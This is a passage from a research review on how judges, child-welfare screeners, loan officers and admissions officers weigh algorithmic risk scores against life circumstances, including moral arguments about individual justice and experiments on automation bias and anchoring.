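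Virginia removed employment and marital status from its score when it revised the tool in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that this changed incarceration rates, sentence lengths or reoffending.

### Family

Criminal risk scores account for family life only in part. Virginia's original score included marital status but not whether a defendant looked after children. Judges there were more lenient with women than with men who had the same score, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges may have been reluctant to separate mothers from their children. But the comparison did not identify which defendants were parents, so judges may have been lenient towards women for other reasons.

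Child-welfare decisions are about families. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It shows a score to call screeners, the staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the original tool as having two models, which the county had trained on cases from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that a child would end up living away from home after an investigation, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would call the hotline about the child again. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases, and screeners saw the highest score from either model for any child in the case.

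The models predicted whether a child would be removed from home or be the subject of a second call, not directly whether a parent would harm the child. Officials and courts decide on removal, and a second call depends on someone noticing the family and reporting it. A family with watchful neighbours may be more likely to be reported again even if its children are as safe as anyone else's. Showing only the highest score also affects larger families, because each extra child is another chance of a high score.

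The inputs included demographic details, earlier contact with child-welfare services, public benefits, criminal justice records and behavioural health records. The models used these records for everyone connected with the case, so a grandmother's past could affect the score as well as a parent's. A family that relies on public services may leave more records than one that pays for private help. A record of treatment or benefits could mean that the family is in trouble or that it is getting the support it needs.

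Screeners could see the same records, but each case had hundreds of pieces of data, and it was hard to use them consistently during a working day. Screeners also had information that was not in the score, especially what the caller had just told them. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that recent investigations and the agency's resources matter, and that the county did not expect screeners to follow the score every time. However, if a child's risk score for removal from home was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

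Two invented calls show why a screener might disagree with the score. In one, a teacher reports that a girl with bruises said her father hit her. The family has almost no official records, so its score is 3, but the screener would want an investigation because of what the girl said. In the other, a neighbour complains about an untidy garden and a noisy toddler. The parents had contact with child-welfare services years ago and their score is 17, but nothing in the call suggests the child is in danger.

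The untidy garden is the harder case. The complaint may be trivial, as the screener believes, even if the family is likely to come to the county's attention again, as the score predicts. An investigation might find a problem the neighbour could not see, or it might put the family through a frightening experience because of its past. The screener has to decide how much weight to give a prediction about the coming months when the caller has described nothing serious today.

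A reviewer also needs to know which family circumstances the score already includes. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical article that draws on reporting by The Markup, describes a New York City child-welfare score with 279 variables, including the mother's age, the neighbourhood and the family's finances. According to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), even caseworkers are not told that this score exists. If so, a caseworker who worries about a young mother's age cannot know that it may already have influenced which cases get extra attention.

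*The Number That Knocks* comes from a campaigning organisation and is hostile to such tools, so its conclusions need some caution. It reported in July 2026 that a federal disability discrimination inquiry into the Pittsburgh-area tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. Oregon had stopped using a similar tool after an Associated Press investigation. But the federal government was still encouraging new predictive tools through a $6 million programme for state, territorial and tribal agencies that wanted to try them in child welfare.

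### Business circumstances

Unlike a judge sentencing a 19-year-old, a loan officer considering a small firm usually cares most about the outcome the score predicts, which is whether the borrower will repay. The officer may still disagree with the score because the firm's prospects are hard to capture on a form.

*Towards Responsible AI*, a study by Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues with staff at an Italian bank, describes loan officers as intermediaries between the bank and its customers, which gives them access to outside information. At the repair shop, an officer could see whether bicycles are waiting for repair and whether the tools are in good condition. A business plan would show how much work the owner expects after parental leave, and the officer could compare this with the bookings. If the bank has known the owner for ten years, the officer may remember that the shop made every payment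 through an earlier bad winter.

Economists call this kind of knowledge soft information, because it is difficult to turn into a number and difficult for someone who wasn't there to check. Hard information, such as an account balance or a missed payment, means much the same to anyone who reads it. The difference depends partly on what the bank records. The ten years of payments are hard information if they are in the bank's database, and the bank could add them to its model. The officer's belief that the owner is honest about problems is much harder to add.

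Soft information can count against a borrower too. An officer might find that the repair shop's best customer has moved away, or that the business plan assumes twice as many repairs as one person could do. A new business may suffer simply because nobody at the bank knows it yet. This particularly affects younger owners, who may also have a short credit history.

A visit can also give the officer misleading impressions like those Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in judges. A full order book and a confident owner can both make an officer feel better about a loan, but only the order book is obviously connected to next year's income. A long relationship has similar risks, since an officer who likes a customer may find it hard to refuse them a loan that a stranger would not get.

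A bank could measure how much the visits add to its risk score. Suppose it lends to 200 repair shops, each with an estimated 20% chance of default. Before each loan, an officer visits the shop and rates its prospects as good or poor, with 100 shops in each group. If 12 of the shops rated good and 28 of those rated poor later default, the overall rate is still 20%, but the officers have found a real difference that the score missed. A bank with a cut-off of 15% could then lend to shops rated good and refuse the others. If 20 shops default in each group, the officers learned nothing useful about repayment from the visits.

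A bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants, so the test requires it to lend even to shops that its officers rate as poor. It also has to record each rating before the outcome is known, because an officer may remember doubts about a business that failed but forget the same doubts about one that succeeded.

| Circumstance | Usual effect on the score | Usual effect on the reviewer | Does the model normally contain it? |
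|---|---|---|---|
| Youth, in court | Raises predicted reoffending, often by a lot | Often lowers blame and favours a lighter sentence, though studies disagree | Yes, in almost every tool |
| Low income or no job | Raises predicted risk | Can lower blame or increase worry about the future | Usually in lending; often in court, through employment or education |
| Caring for children, in court | Usually none | May favour leniency | Usually not, although some tools include marital status |
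| A family's history, in child welfare | Varies with the type of record and the model | Varies with what the caller reports | Official records, yes; the details of the call, usually not |
| A small firm's prospects | Recorded finances can raise or lower predicted risk | A visit, plan or long relationship can help or hurt the applicant | Recorded finances, yes; the officer's impressions, usually not |

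## Moral arguments about judging a person by a score

A judge who declines to jail a young defendant may accept the defendant's high risk score but think it wrong to jail someone because of what similar people did. Researchers have asked patients, employees and members of the public why they object to decisions made this way, and philosophers have debated whether those objections are sound. The research indicates which moral reasons are common, but not how often professional reviewers act on them.

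### What people object to

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each case, a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or frozen their bank account on suspicion of money laundering.

The study takes its title from the words of a participant who thought the system had ignored a man's actual ability. Another participant disliked comparing a man with other people because "he isn't the same person".

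More information would have answered some of the objections. One participant thought a bank ought to know more about its applicant. Another pointed out that a past borrower might have failed to repay because he suddenly became terminally ill, which would make his case a poor basis for judging anyone else. But more information would not have answered the participant who complained that people do not choose where they are born, or the one who found "no sense of negotiation" in an automated decision.

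Other participants accepted the decisions. One understood why an insurer would charge a young man more, since young men have more accidents. Another thought a loan refusal was fair because the bank had told the applicant that he would have succeeded with £2,000 more income or a smaller loan. One woman thought a man deserved the outcome given how the model worked, but in court she would have argued that nobody knew his circumstances.

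The researchers also tested four ways of explaining a decision:

- An *input influence* explanation lists how much each fact counted for or against the person.
- A *sensitivity* explanation describes what would have changed the result, such as a higher income.
- A *case-based* explanation describes a similar past customer and what happened to them.
- A *demographic* explanation gives the results for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

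In an online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. But in a second experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. They found the decisions with case-based explanations least fair, most consistently when compared with those with sensitivity explanations.

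One of the invented customers, Sarah, learned that she had missed the cheapest insurance because a similar driver called Claire later had an accident. People may have disliked this explanation because it judged Sarah by what Claire did. They may also have noticed that one driver is very little evidence.

The study did not show anyone a human making the same decisions, so it cannot separate objections to computers from objections to the decisions themselves. People might have objected just as much to a loan officer using a printed table. The researchers also dropped a question about whether people had been able to express their views, partly because it made little sense for an invented case. The experiments therefore could not measure the complaint about negotiation.

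### Which facts seem fair to use

Some people who accept risk scores still object to particular facts used to calculate them. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about judges in Broward County using a computer program to help decide which defendants could go free before trial. Participants rated how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

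These are the answers of the 196 participants from Mechanical Turk. Those who gave a neutral answer make up the rest.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
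| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

A survey firm recruited the other 380 people to resemble the US population. They ranked the ten kinds of information in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

None of the ten kinds of information is a protected attribute, yet most of the Mechanical Turk participants objected to five of them. To find out why, the researchers had people rate each kind on eight properties. These included whether it was relevant, reliable and private, whether the defendant could control it, and whether it could cause the defendant to break the terms of bail. People also rated whether using it could create a vicious cycle. For example, if courts jail people for having friends with criminal records, more people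 will end up with such friends.

Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplying the odds that someone would call the information fair by a factor of 2.47. For a person with a 50% chance of calling it fair, one more point of relevance would raise the chance to 71%, while one more point for the defendant's control over the information would raise it only to 54%. People were also more likely to accept a fact they considered reliable or a cause of the outcome, and less likely to accept one they thought raised privacy concerns or could create a vicious cycle. Two properties related to discrimination had no significant effect once the researchers had accounted for the others.

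A simple model that used only the eight ratings correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk participants' judgements, compared with 57% for guessing "fair" every time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly share a way of reasoning about fairness but disagree about the properties, especially about what causes what. Two people who argue about using a defendant's neighbourhood may therefore have the same moral views and disagree only about whether living in a dangerous area makes someone more likely to break bail, which researchers could investigate.

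This conclusion may be too hopeful. The survey question was whether information was "relevant for making this decision", which is close to asking whether the court should use it. Someone who objects to jailing a man for his brother's crimes might call those crimes irrelevant even if they predict the man's own behaviour well.

Facts may also fail to change people's minds. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups, apparently in part because they disagreed about who was marginalised. Telling them that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their views of these algorithms.

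The low rating for family and friends gives reviewers some reason to be cautious about considering life context, but the question was about criminal records, which would normally count against a defendant. Someone who thinks it unfair to jail a man because of his brother's record may still want the judge to know that the man looks after his daughter.

### Feeling unique and feeling like a number

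One explanation psychologists have proposed for why people dislike being judged by an algorithm comes from medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI system than from a human, and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient.

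The resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers presented the AI care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. Reviewers judge other people, so if the worry about uniqueness applies mainly to oneself, it probably does not explain why a reviewer looks beyond an applicant's score.

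The resistance also has limits, since people on average preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the three experiments in which the AI was sometimes more accurate. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favouring the AI. When the AI was more accurate, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97.

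Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had claimed only that patients resist medical AI when everything else is equal. In a rejoinder, Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification but worried that others would cite the research as if accuracy made no difference. Both sides therefore agree that a patient can dislike an AI doctor and still choose it for its accuracy.

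The other explanation comes from the workplace. Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), argue that employees see algorithms as reducing them to numbers. They call one part of this complaint "quantification", meaning that the algorithm turns qualities such as personality into numbers or ignores them. The other part is "decontextualization", meaning that it judges people's performance without considering their circumstances. An employee whose sales fell while she trained two new colleagues could make both complaints, because the algorithm ignores her skill as a teacher and does not account for why her sales fell.

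In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the same decision. The results also supported the explanation that people assume the algorithm uses less accurate information. The complaint about being treated as a number is therefore partly a factual claim, which could be wrong. For example, a good personnel database might record the two new colleagues even if a manager knows nothing about them.

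Evidence of accuracy does not always persuade people. Newman and colleagues recount that Google's managers once proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. Its engineers rejected the idea, even though the managers could show that the algorithms were as accurate as the existing process and more efficient.

In four related studies, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues tested people in the role of job applicants. Participants thought recruitment by algorithm was less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help. As in the medical experiments, people objected much less when a human remained involved. This should make institutions cautious about treating public approval as proof of good oversight, because applicants usually cannot see whether the reviewer studied the case or simply approved the algorithm's answer. A bank could therefore reassure people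 with a reviewer who changes nothing.

People also weigh their preference for human decision-makers against results. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers with randomly varied error rates. When a human competed with an algorithm, the human's chance of being chosen was 7.6 percentage points higher for decisions about release before trial and 4.3 points higher for loans. But in the release scenario, most people would choose an algorithm if its decisions led to a crime rate at least eight points lower than those of an otherwise identical human. If most participants had thought that judging people by algorithm violated a right, they would presumably have been harder to persuade.

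### Can anyone judge a person as an individual?

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, who led the study of invented cases, defends a version of the objection to judging a person by a score. Individual justice requires a decision to rest on the facts of the person's case and not only on how similar people behaved. In its strict form, it requires the decision-maker to assess each case without generalising from earlier ones. A risk score cannot meet that requirement, so Binns sees individual justice as a possible reason to give humans discretion.

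In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that even judgements that seem to concern only one individual depend on generalisations. A judge who believes an eyewitness, for example, relies on a view about how often such witnesses are right.

The reviewer at the repair shop does the same. Suppose 20% of borrowers with the owner's recorded features default. Among those whose income fell because of parental leave, the rate might be 12%, and among those who also kept their regular customers, it might be 8%. With each question, the reviewer places the owner in a smaller group of more similar borrowers. Everything the reviewer has learned about next year's repayments still comes from what happened to other people.

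Schauer's reply defeats the strict demand, since no human reviewer could meet that demand. But some generalisations are still better than others. An 8% estimate that accounts for the leave and the customers is a better basis for a decision than a 20% estimate that ignores them, if enough past cases support the 8% estimate.

In *We Are All Different* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a decision-maker can treat someone as an individual while using statistics about them. Roughly, the decision-maker must use the relevant information that is reasonably available. The bank fails this duty if it never asks why the shop's income fell. A reviewer who refuses to look at a well-tested score may fail it too, because the score is also relevant information.

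However, using more information can seem less respectful. A brother's arrests may help a court predict what a defendant will do, but most people in the bail survey thought it unfair to use them. Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) helps explain this reaction. For Eidelson, respecting someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their own life, and not assuming they are incapable of choosing differently from other people like them. A court that relies heavily on the brother's arrests judges the defendant by the brother's choices.

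Asking whether someone chose their circumstances helps less in the repair shop case. The owner chose to take parental leave, so a strict lender could say the lost income resulted from that choice. A reviewer who wants to excuse the lost income must also believe that banks should not penalise people for looking after a baby.

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that even a very accurate rule may not suit a particular person. Before an institution applies a rule to someone, they say, it should take care to exclude that possibility, and it should take more care when a mistake could do more harm. It should consider how closely the rule fits the individual, how uncertain the prediction is and how much harm the decision could cause.

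Schauer's reply does not defeat this right, because the right allows generalisation. It would require very little checking before a shop decided which discount voucher to send someone, and a lot before a court decided to send someone to jail. Courts would still find it difficult to apply, because releasing a defendant who might be an exception puts some of the risk on a possible victim.

### Reasons that a better prediction cannot answer

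If a court could foresee with certainty whether a defendant would commit another crime, nobody could complain that it had confused the defendant with other people or missed a fact that affected the forecast. The judge would still have to decide what sentence the defendant deserved.

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) came close to testing this in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*. They showed 90 people pairs of invented defendants and asked which one deserved more leniency. The descriptions included whether each defendant would in fact reoffend within two years, so participants did not have to guess this from the other facts.

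Participants who knew whether a defendant would reoffend still used the other facts. On average, a felony charge counted against a defendant slightly more than reoffending did, with weights of −0.46 and −0.41. Earlier convictions also counted against defendants, and being under 25 counted in their favour. The question explicitly asked what defendants deserved, which encouraged participants to think about blame. Even so, the result shows that people who know whether a defendant will reoffend can have reasons for leniency that do not depend on it.

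Blame concerns what someone has already done. A 19-year-old whose friends dared him to steal a car may be less to blame for the theft, whether or not he steals another next year. Desert, or what someone ought to receive for their conduct, also depends on how serious the theft was.

A judge who considers hardship also has to make predictions, but usually about the effects of prison rather than about reoffending. Prison may be much worse for a defendant who needs regular hospital treatment, or for a defendant's daughter who would have to go into foster care. A score for reoffending does not measure these effects.

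A judge who shows mercy gives someone a lighter punishment than they deserve. The judge can do this for a defendant who is fully to blame and quite likely to offend again. With a more accurate score, the judge could better estimate the risk to other people, but would still have to decide whether mercy was worth that risk.

These reasons have less force in lending. Banks do not normally grant loans to reward good conduct, and a borrower's hardship can be a reason to refuse. If the repair shop's owner can't repay, they may lose the shop because of a loan that seemed kind. The claim that banks should not penalise parents is still a moral one, but anyone who makes it should consider whether the loan would help this parent.

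### Mercy and equal treatment

Mercy can itself be unfair. If two defendants committed the same crime in the same circumstances, a judge who spares only one treats like cases differently. Judges may also disagree about which circumstances deserve mercy, so a defendant's sentence could depend on who hears the case.

The experiment on leniency gives some reason to worry about who receives it. Most participants said that a defendant's gender should not affect the decision, yet on average they judged women more deserving of leniency than men. Younger participants also favoured younger defendants, while older participants slightly favoured older ones. Yaghini and colleagues had only 90 participants, with too few older people for the age comparison to be more than suggestive. But it fits the familiar worry that people more easily forgive those who resemble them.

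A fixed rule reduces the influence of sympathy. A bank that refuses everyone with a risk above 15% cannot favour an applicant for telling a moving story. Schauer sees some justice in applying the same rule to everyone, even though it ignores real differences between people.

But a score can also violate the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two shops each have a 20% risk, one because its owner took parental leave and the other because its owner kept gambling away the takings. If that difference matters morally, a bank that refuses both for the same reason has treated unlike cases alike. Someone has to decide which differences matter before judging whether the bank was consistent.

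Giving a reason for an exception can make mercy more consistent. A reviewer who approves the repair shop's loan because of parental leave accepts that the next applicant in the same position has a similar claim. The bank could make it a rule to ignore income lost during parental leave, which would help quiet applicants as much as persuasive ones. But the next applicant may have closed her shop for six months to care for her dying father, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the reason for the rule also applies to her.

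## How far a displayed score moves the decision

A reviewer who excuses the repair shop's bad year has probably already seen the 20% risk score. Without it, the reviewer might have approved the loan more readily or decided the same way. The bank's records can't show which, because they contain only the decision the reviewer made with the score on the screen.

### Measuring a score's influence

How often reviewers agree with a score is a poor measure of its influence, because a reviewer's judgment and the score can both reflect the same circumstance, such as an applicant's low income. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges agreed with a risk tool's bail recommendations in nearly 70% of cases. But according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of an experiment there, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval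 about 1.7 to 9.5), so they would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway.

A better test is to give reviewers the same case with different scores. Suppose 200 loan officers read the repair shop's file, half with a 20% risk on the cover and half with a 12% risk. If 30 of the 100 who see 20% approve the loan, and 55 of the 100 who see 12% do, the lower score raised the approval rate by 25 percentage points.

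Officers should pay attention to an accurate score, so a large effect is not necessarily a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so a test for it has to include outputs that people could have recognised as wrong. The opposite mistake is to discount a score, giving it less weight than its accuracy deserves. An average can hide both mistakes, because if half the officers copy the score and half ignore it, the office as a whole will seem to rely on it moderately.

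*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example of automation bias. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, yet 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. These figures are worrying but don't prove that the officials are careless, because many of their agreements may concern low-risk prisoners, and 18% could still be well above the rate for other prisoners.

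### Two scores for the same applicant

Researchers can't easily run the repair shop test on real people, because they would have to give some applicants a deliberately worse score. Lee and colleagues avoided this at the selective university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. They used two similarly accurate models, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions round, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced it.

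The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

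Lee and colleagues say their results rule out a substantial effect, but this depends on what counts as substantial. The university admitted few of these applicants, so an increase of one percentage point would raise someone's chance from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of a quarter that an applicant might reasonably care about.

Other results support the researchers' conclusion. If officers relied heavily on the scores, a large gap between the two models' scores should have affected decisions more than a small one, but the estimates rose and fell with no clear pattern. The researchers also found no consistent effect among the 3,561 applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. These applicants had a better chance of admission, so a score had more room to change the decision.

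Applicants with high scores were still much more likely to get in, whichever model the officers saw. This is unsurprising, since the models were trained on earlier officers' decisions and used many of the same facts as the officers, such as grades.

To explain the null result, Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it as a rough guide and treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show what officers would have done without a score, because every application came with one. Either explanation fits a holistic review, in which officers also read recommendation letters that the models never used.

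The result also does not show that the officers were good at catching the models' mistakes, because an officer who never looked at the score would avoid its errors too, but would learn nothing from it.

### Changing how much risk matters

A score can change a reviewer's estimate of the risk, and it can also change how much weight the reviewer gives that risk against other aims. The experiment in which risk information reversed judges' treatment of a richer and a poorer man could not separate these effects, because the researchers saw only the judges' decisions.

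In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some considered whether to release defendants before trial, while others considered government home-improvement loans meant for people who cannot get affordable bank loans. Half the participants in each setting saw a risk score as a percentage, with no recommendation.

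About a quarter of the participants estimated each person's risk, and the rest made decisions. The researchers separated these tasks because estimating risk might have made people think about it more when they decided. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

In the bail setting, the chance of detention rose more steeply with perceived risk when people saw the score. If *r* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is 3, the researchers' model gives these log-odds of detention (the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release):

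- Without the score: −2.74 + 0.60*r*
- With the score: −3.88 + 0.87*r*

Seeing the score made detention less likely for defendants with a perceived risk below about 42% and more likely for those above it. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for one at 60%.

For loans, showing people the score reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led them to approve more applications. But the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. People thought the applicants were safer but were also less willing to accept risk, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

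Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. The rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9%, compared with 23.2% when they also simulated people's greater caution. In the bail setting, the extra attention to risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Participants who saw the score became more sensitive to risk in their decisions, but they did not seem to notice the change. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. A bank therefore can't find out how much a score influences its staff just by asking them.

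One weakness is that only the people who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they may have paid closer attention to the score than the people who made decisions. If so, the decision-makers' perceived risk fell by less than the researchers assumed, and some of their apparent caution about loans could come from neglecting the score.

### A trial with working judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a risk score on real cases in Dane County. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. It uses age and criminal history, and comes with a recommendation on bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the case number was even.

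The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Without the PSA, judges released 705 of 943 people (74.8%) on a signed promise to return, with no cash bail. With it, they released 705 of 948 (74.4%) on the same terms.

The PSA may have changed some decisions even though the totals were almost identical. Agreement with its recommendations rose slightly, and the totals would stay the same if it led judges to require bail from some people and drop it for a similar number of others. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs of this. Judges who saw the PSA seemed more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the data were preliminary and only about a fifth of the people were women.

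*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes this trial as one of very few experimental evaluations of such tools.

### Mistakes that people leave alone

Small average effects are more worrying when reviewers follow bad scores and change good ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found this pattern in an experiment with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted how well American high school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, while 184 could adjust it.

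The form already contained the prediction, so participants could accept it by leaving it unchanged. They still changed it 63% of the time, which suggests that most were not just approving whatever they saw. But they changed the predictions with the largest errors slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by less when they did (an average of 9.6 percentile points versus 11.3). They also made smaller changes to the model's predictions than to another person's, although the two sets of predictions were nearly identical.

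The gap between 60% and 64% is small, and participants had little chance of spotting the worst errors because they saw the same facts as the model. Nothing on the screen would have revealed that a student with an ordinary profile had an exceptional talent for maths. A teacher who had seen the student's work might have corrected the prediction. The experiment is therefore a better guide to reviewers who only reread the model's inputs than to those who know more about the person.

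People who could adjust the predictions were more likely to choose the model over another person as their source, and they felt more confident in their answers. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the true result by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who could not make adjustments.

### Judges who ignored the tool

Reviewers can also disregard a tool completely. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a tool the state introduced in 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. When a defendant's score is low or high, it recommends that the judge seek more information, usually a background report.

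Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Several didn't know where its recommendation appeared on their forms. One refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss found that most judges didn't consider this tool useful, and that general doubts about risk tools were usually a secondary reason for not using it. Roughly half objected that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most already had settled habits about ordering reports, and many thought the reports contained little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Some had good reasons not to order one, since a report could take 60 days or more and a low-risk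 defendant might spend that time in jail.

These judges also never saw a score. After years of public criticism, the commission had reduced the display to the words "Additional Information" or "NA". We can therefore infer little from their indifference about how they would have responded to a score.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. She thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges. If so, other judges may have paid even less attention to this tool.

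### What may explain the differences

The five studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Reviewers | What they had besides the tool's output | How the output appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | The whole application, including letters | Score from 1 to 10, no recommendation |
| Imai and colleagues | Judges | A police statement and sometimes facts about work and family | Scores and a recommendation |
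| Green and Chen | Online participants | A profile with seven facts | Percentage risk, no recommendation |
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | A profile with nine facts | A prediction already filled in |
| Pruss | Judges | The case at sentencing and sometimes a background report | "Additional Information" or "NA" |

Expertise may help explain why the professionals in these studies seem harder to influence than the online participants, but professionals can still be influenced. The score changed how Virginia's judges sentenced, and Green and Chen cite research suggesting that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases of laypeople.

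The amount of other information may matter more. A participant given seven facts about a defendant has little to weigh against a percentage, whereas an admissions officer has a whole application. A trial in Utah could help test this. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and that the researchers randomly chose which defendants' cases came with the PSA. If the PSA influences decisions more in Utah than in Dane County, the reason could be that Utah judges have less other information, although the two court systems differ in other ways.

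Reviewers in a hurry may lean on a score because reading the file takes longer. Green and Chen's participants spent about 19 minutes on the experiment, or less than 40 seconds per decision. However, the admissions officers were under pressure from rising numbers of applications, and their decisions did not follow the displayed score. None of these studies varied how much time people had, so the effect of time pressure remains a guess.

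Targets and fear of blame could make reviewers more lenient or stricter. A loan officer who has to approve 20 loans a month may welcome a low risk score and look for reasons to dismiss a high one, but fear of blame could make the same officer more cautious. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, decision-makers may become too harsh because only their lenient mistakes come to light. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or a jailed defendant would have come to court.

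The article also discusses the economist Alex Albright's distinction between predicting what will happen and recommending what the judge should do about it. A recommendation to release someone might make a nervous judge feel safer about doing so, even if the judge learned nothing new about the risk. Virginia's score came with a recommendation and had a measurable effect, whereas the university's score came without one and had no measurable effect. But the recommendations from Dane County's tool had only a small effect on agreement, so adding a recommendation doesn't guarantee a large effect.

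### Before or after the file

People who see a score first may anchor on it, meaning they start from the score and adjust too little. Agudo and colleagues tested this on 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. An invented AI system rated the chance of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

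About half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating. The rest saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. These are the shares whose own judgements were correct:

| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (one case) | 66% | 37% |
| AI right (both cases correct) | 35% | 63% |

Seeing the AI's output first improved people's decisions when the output was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The better order therefore depends partly on how often the AI makes mistakes.

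Judging first also gave less protection than the table suggests. People who judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Many of them abandoned a right answer they had reached alone, and only 43% were right at this stage, compared with 34% of the other group given the same choice. The difference was not statistically significant.

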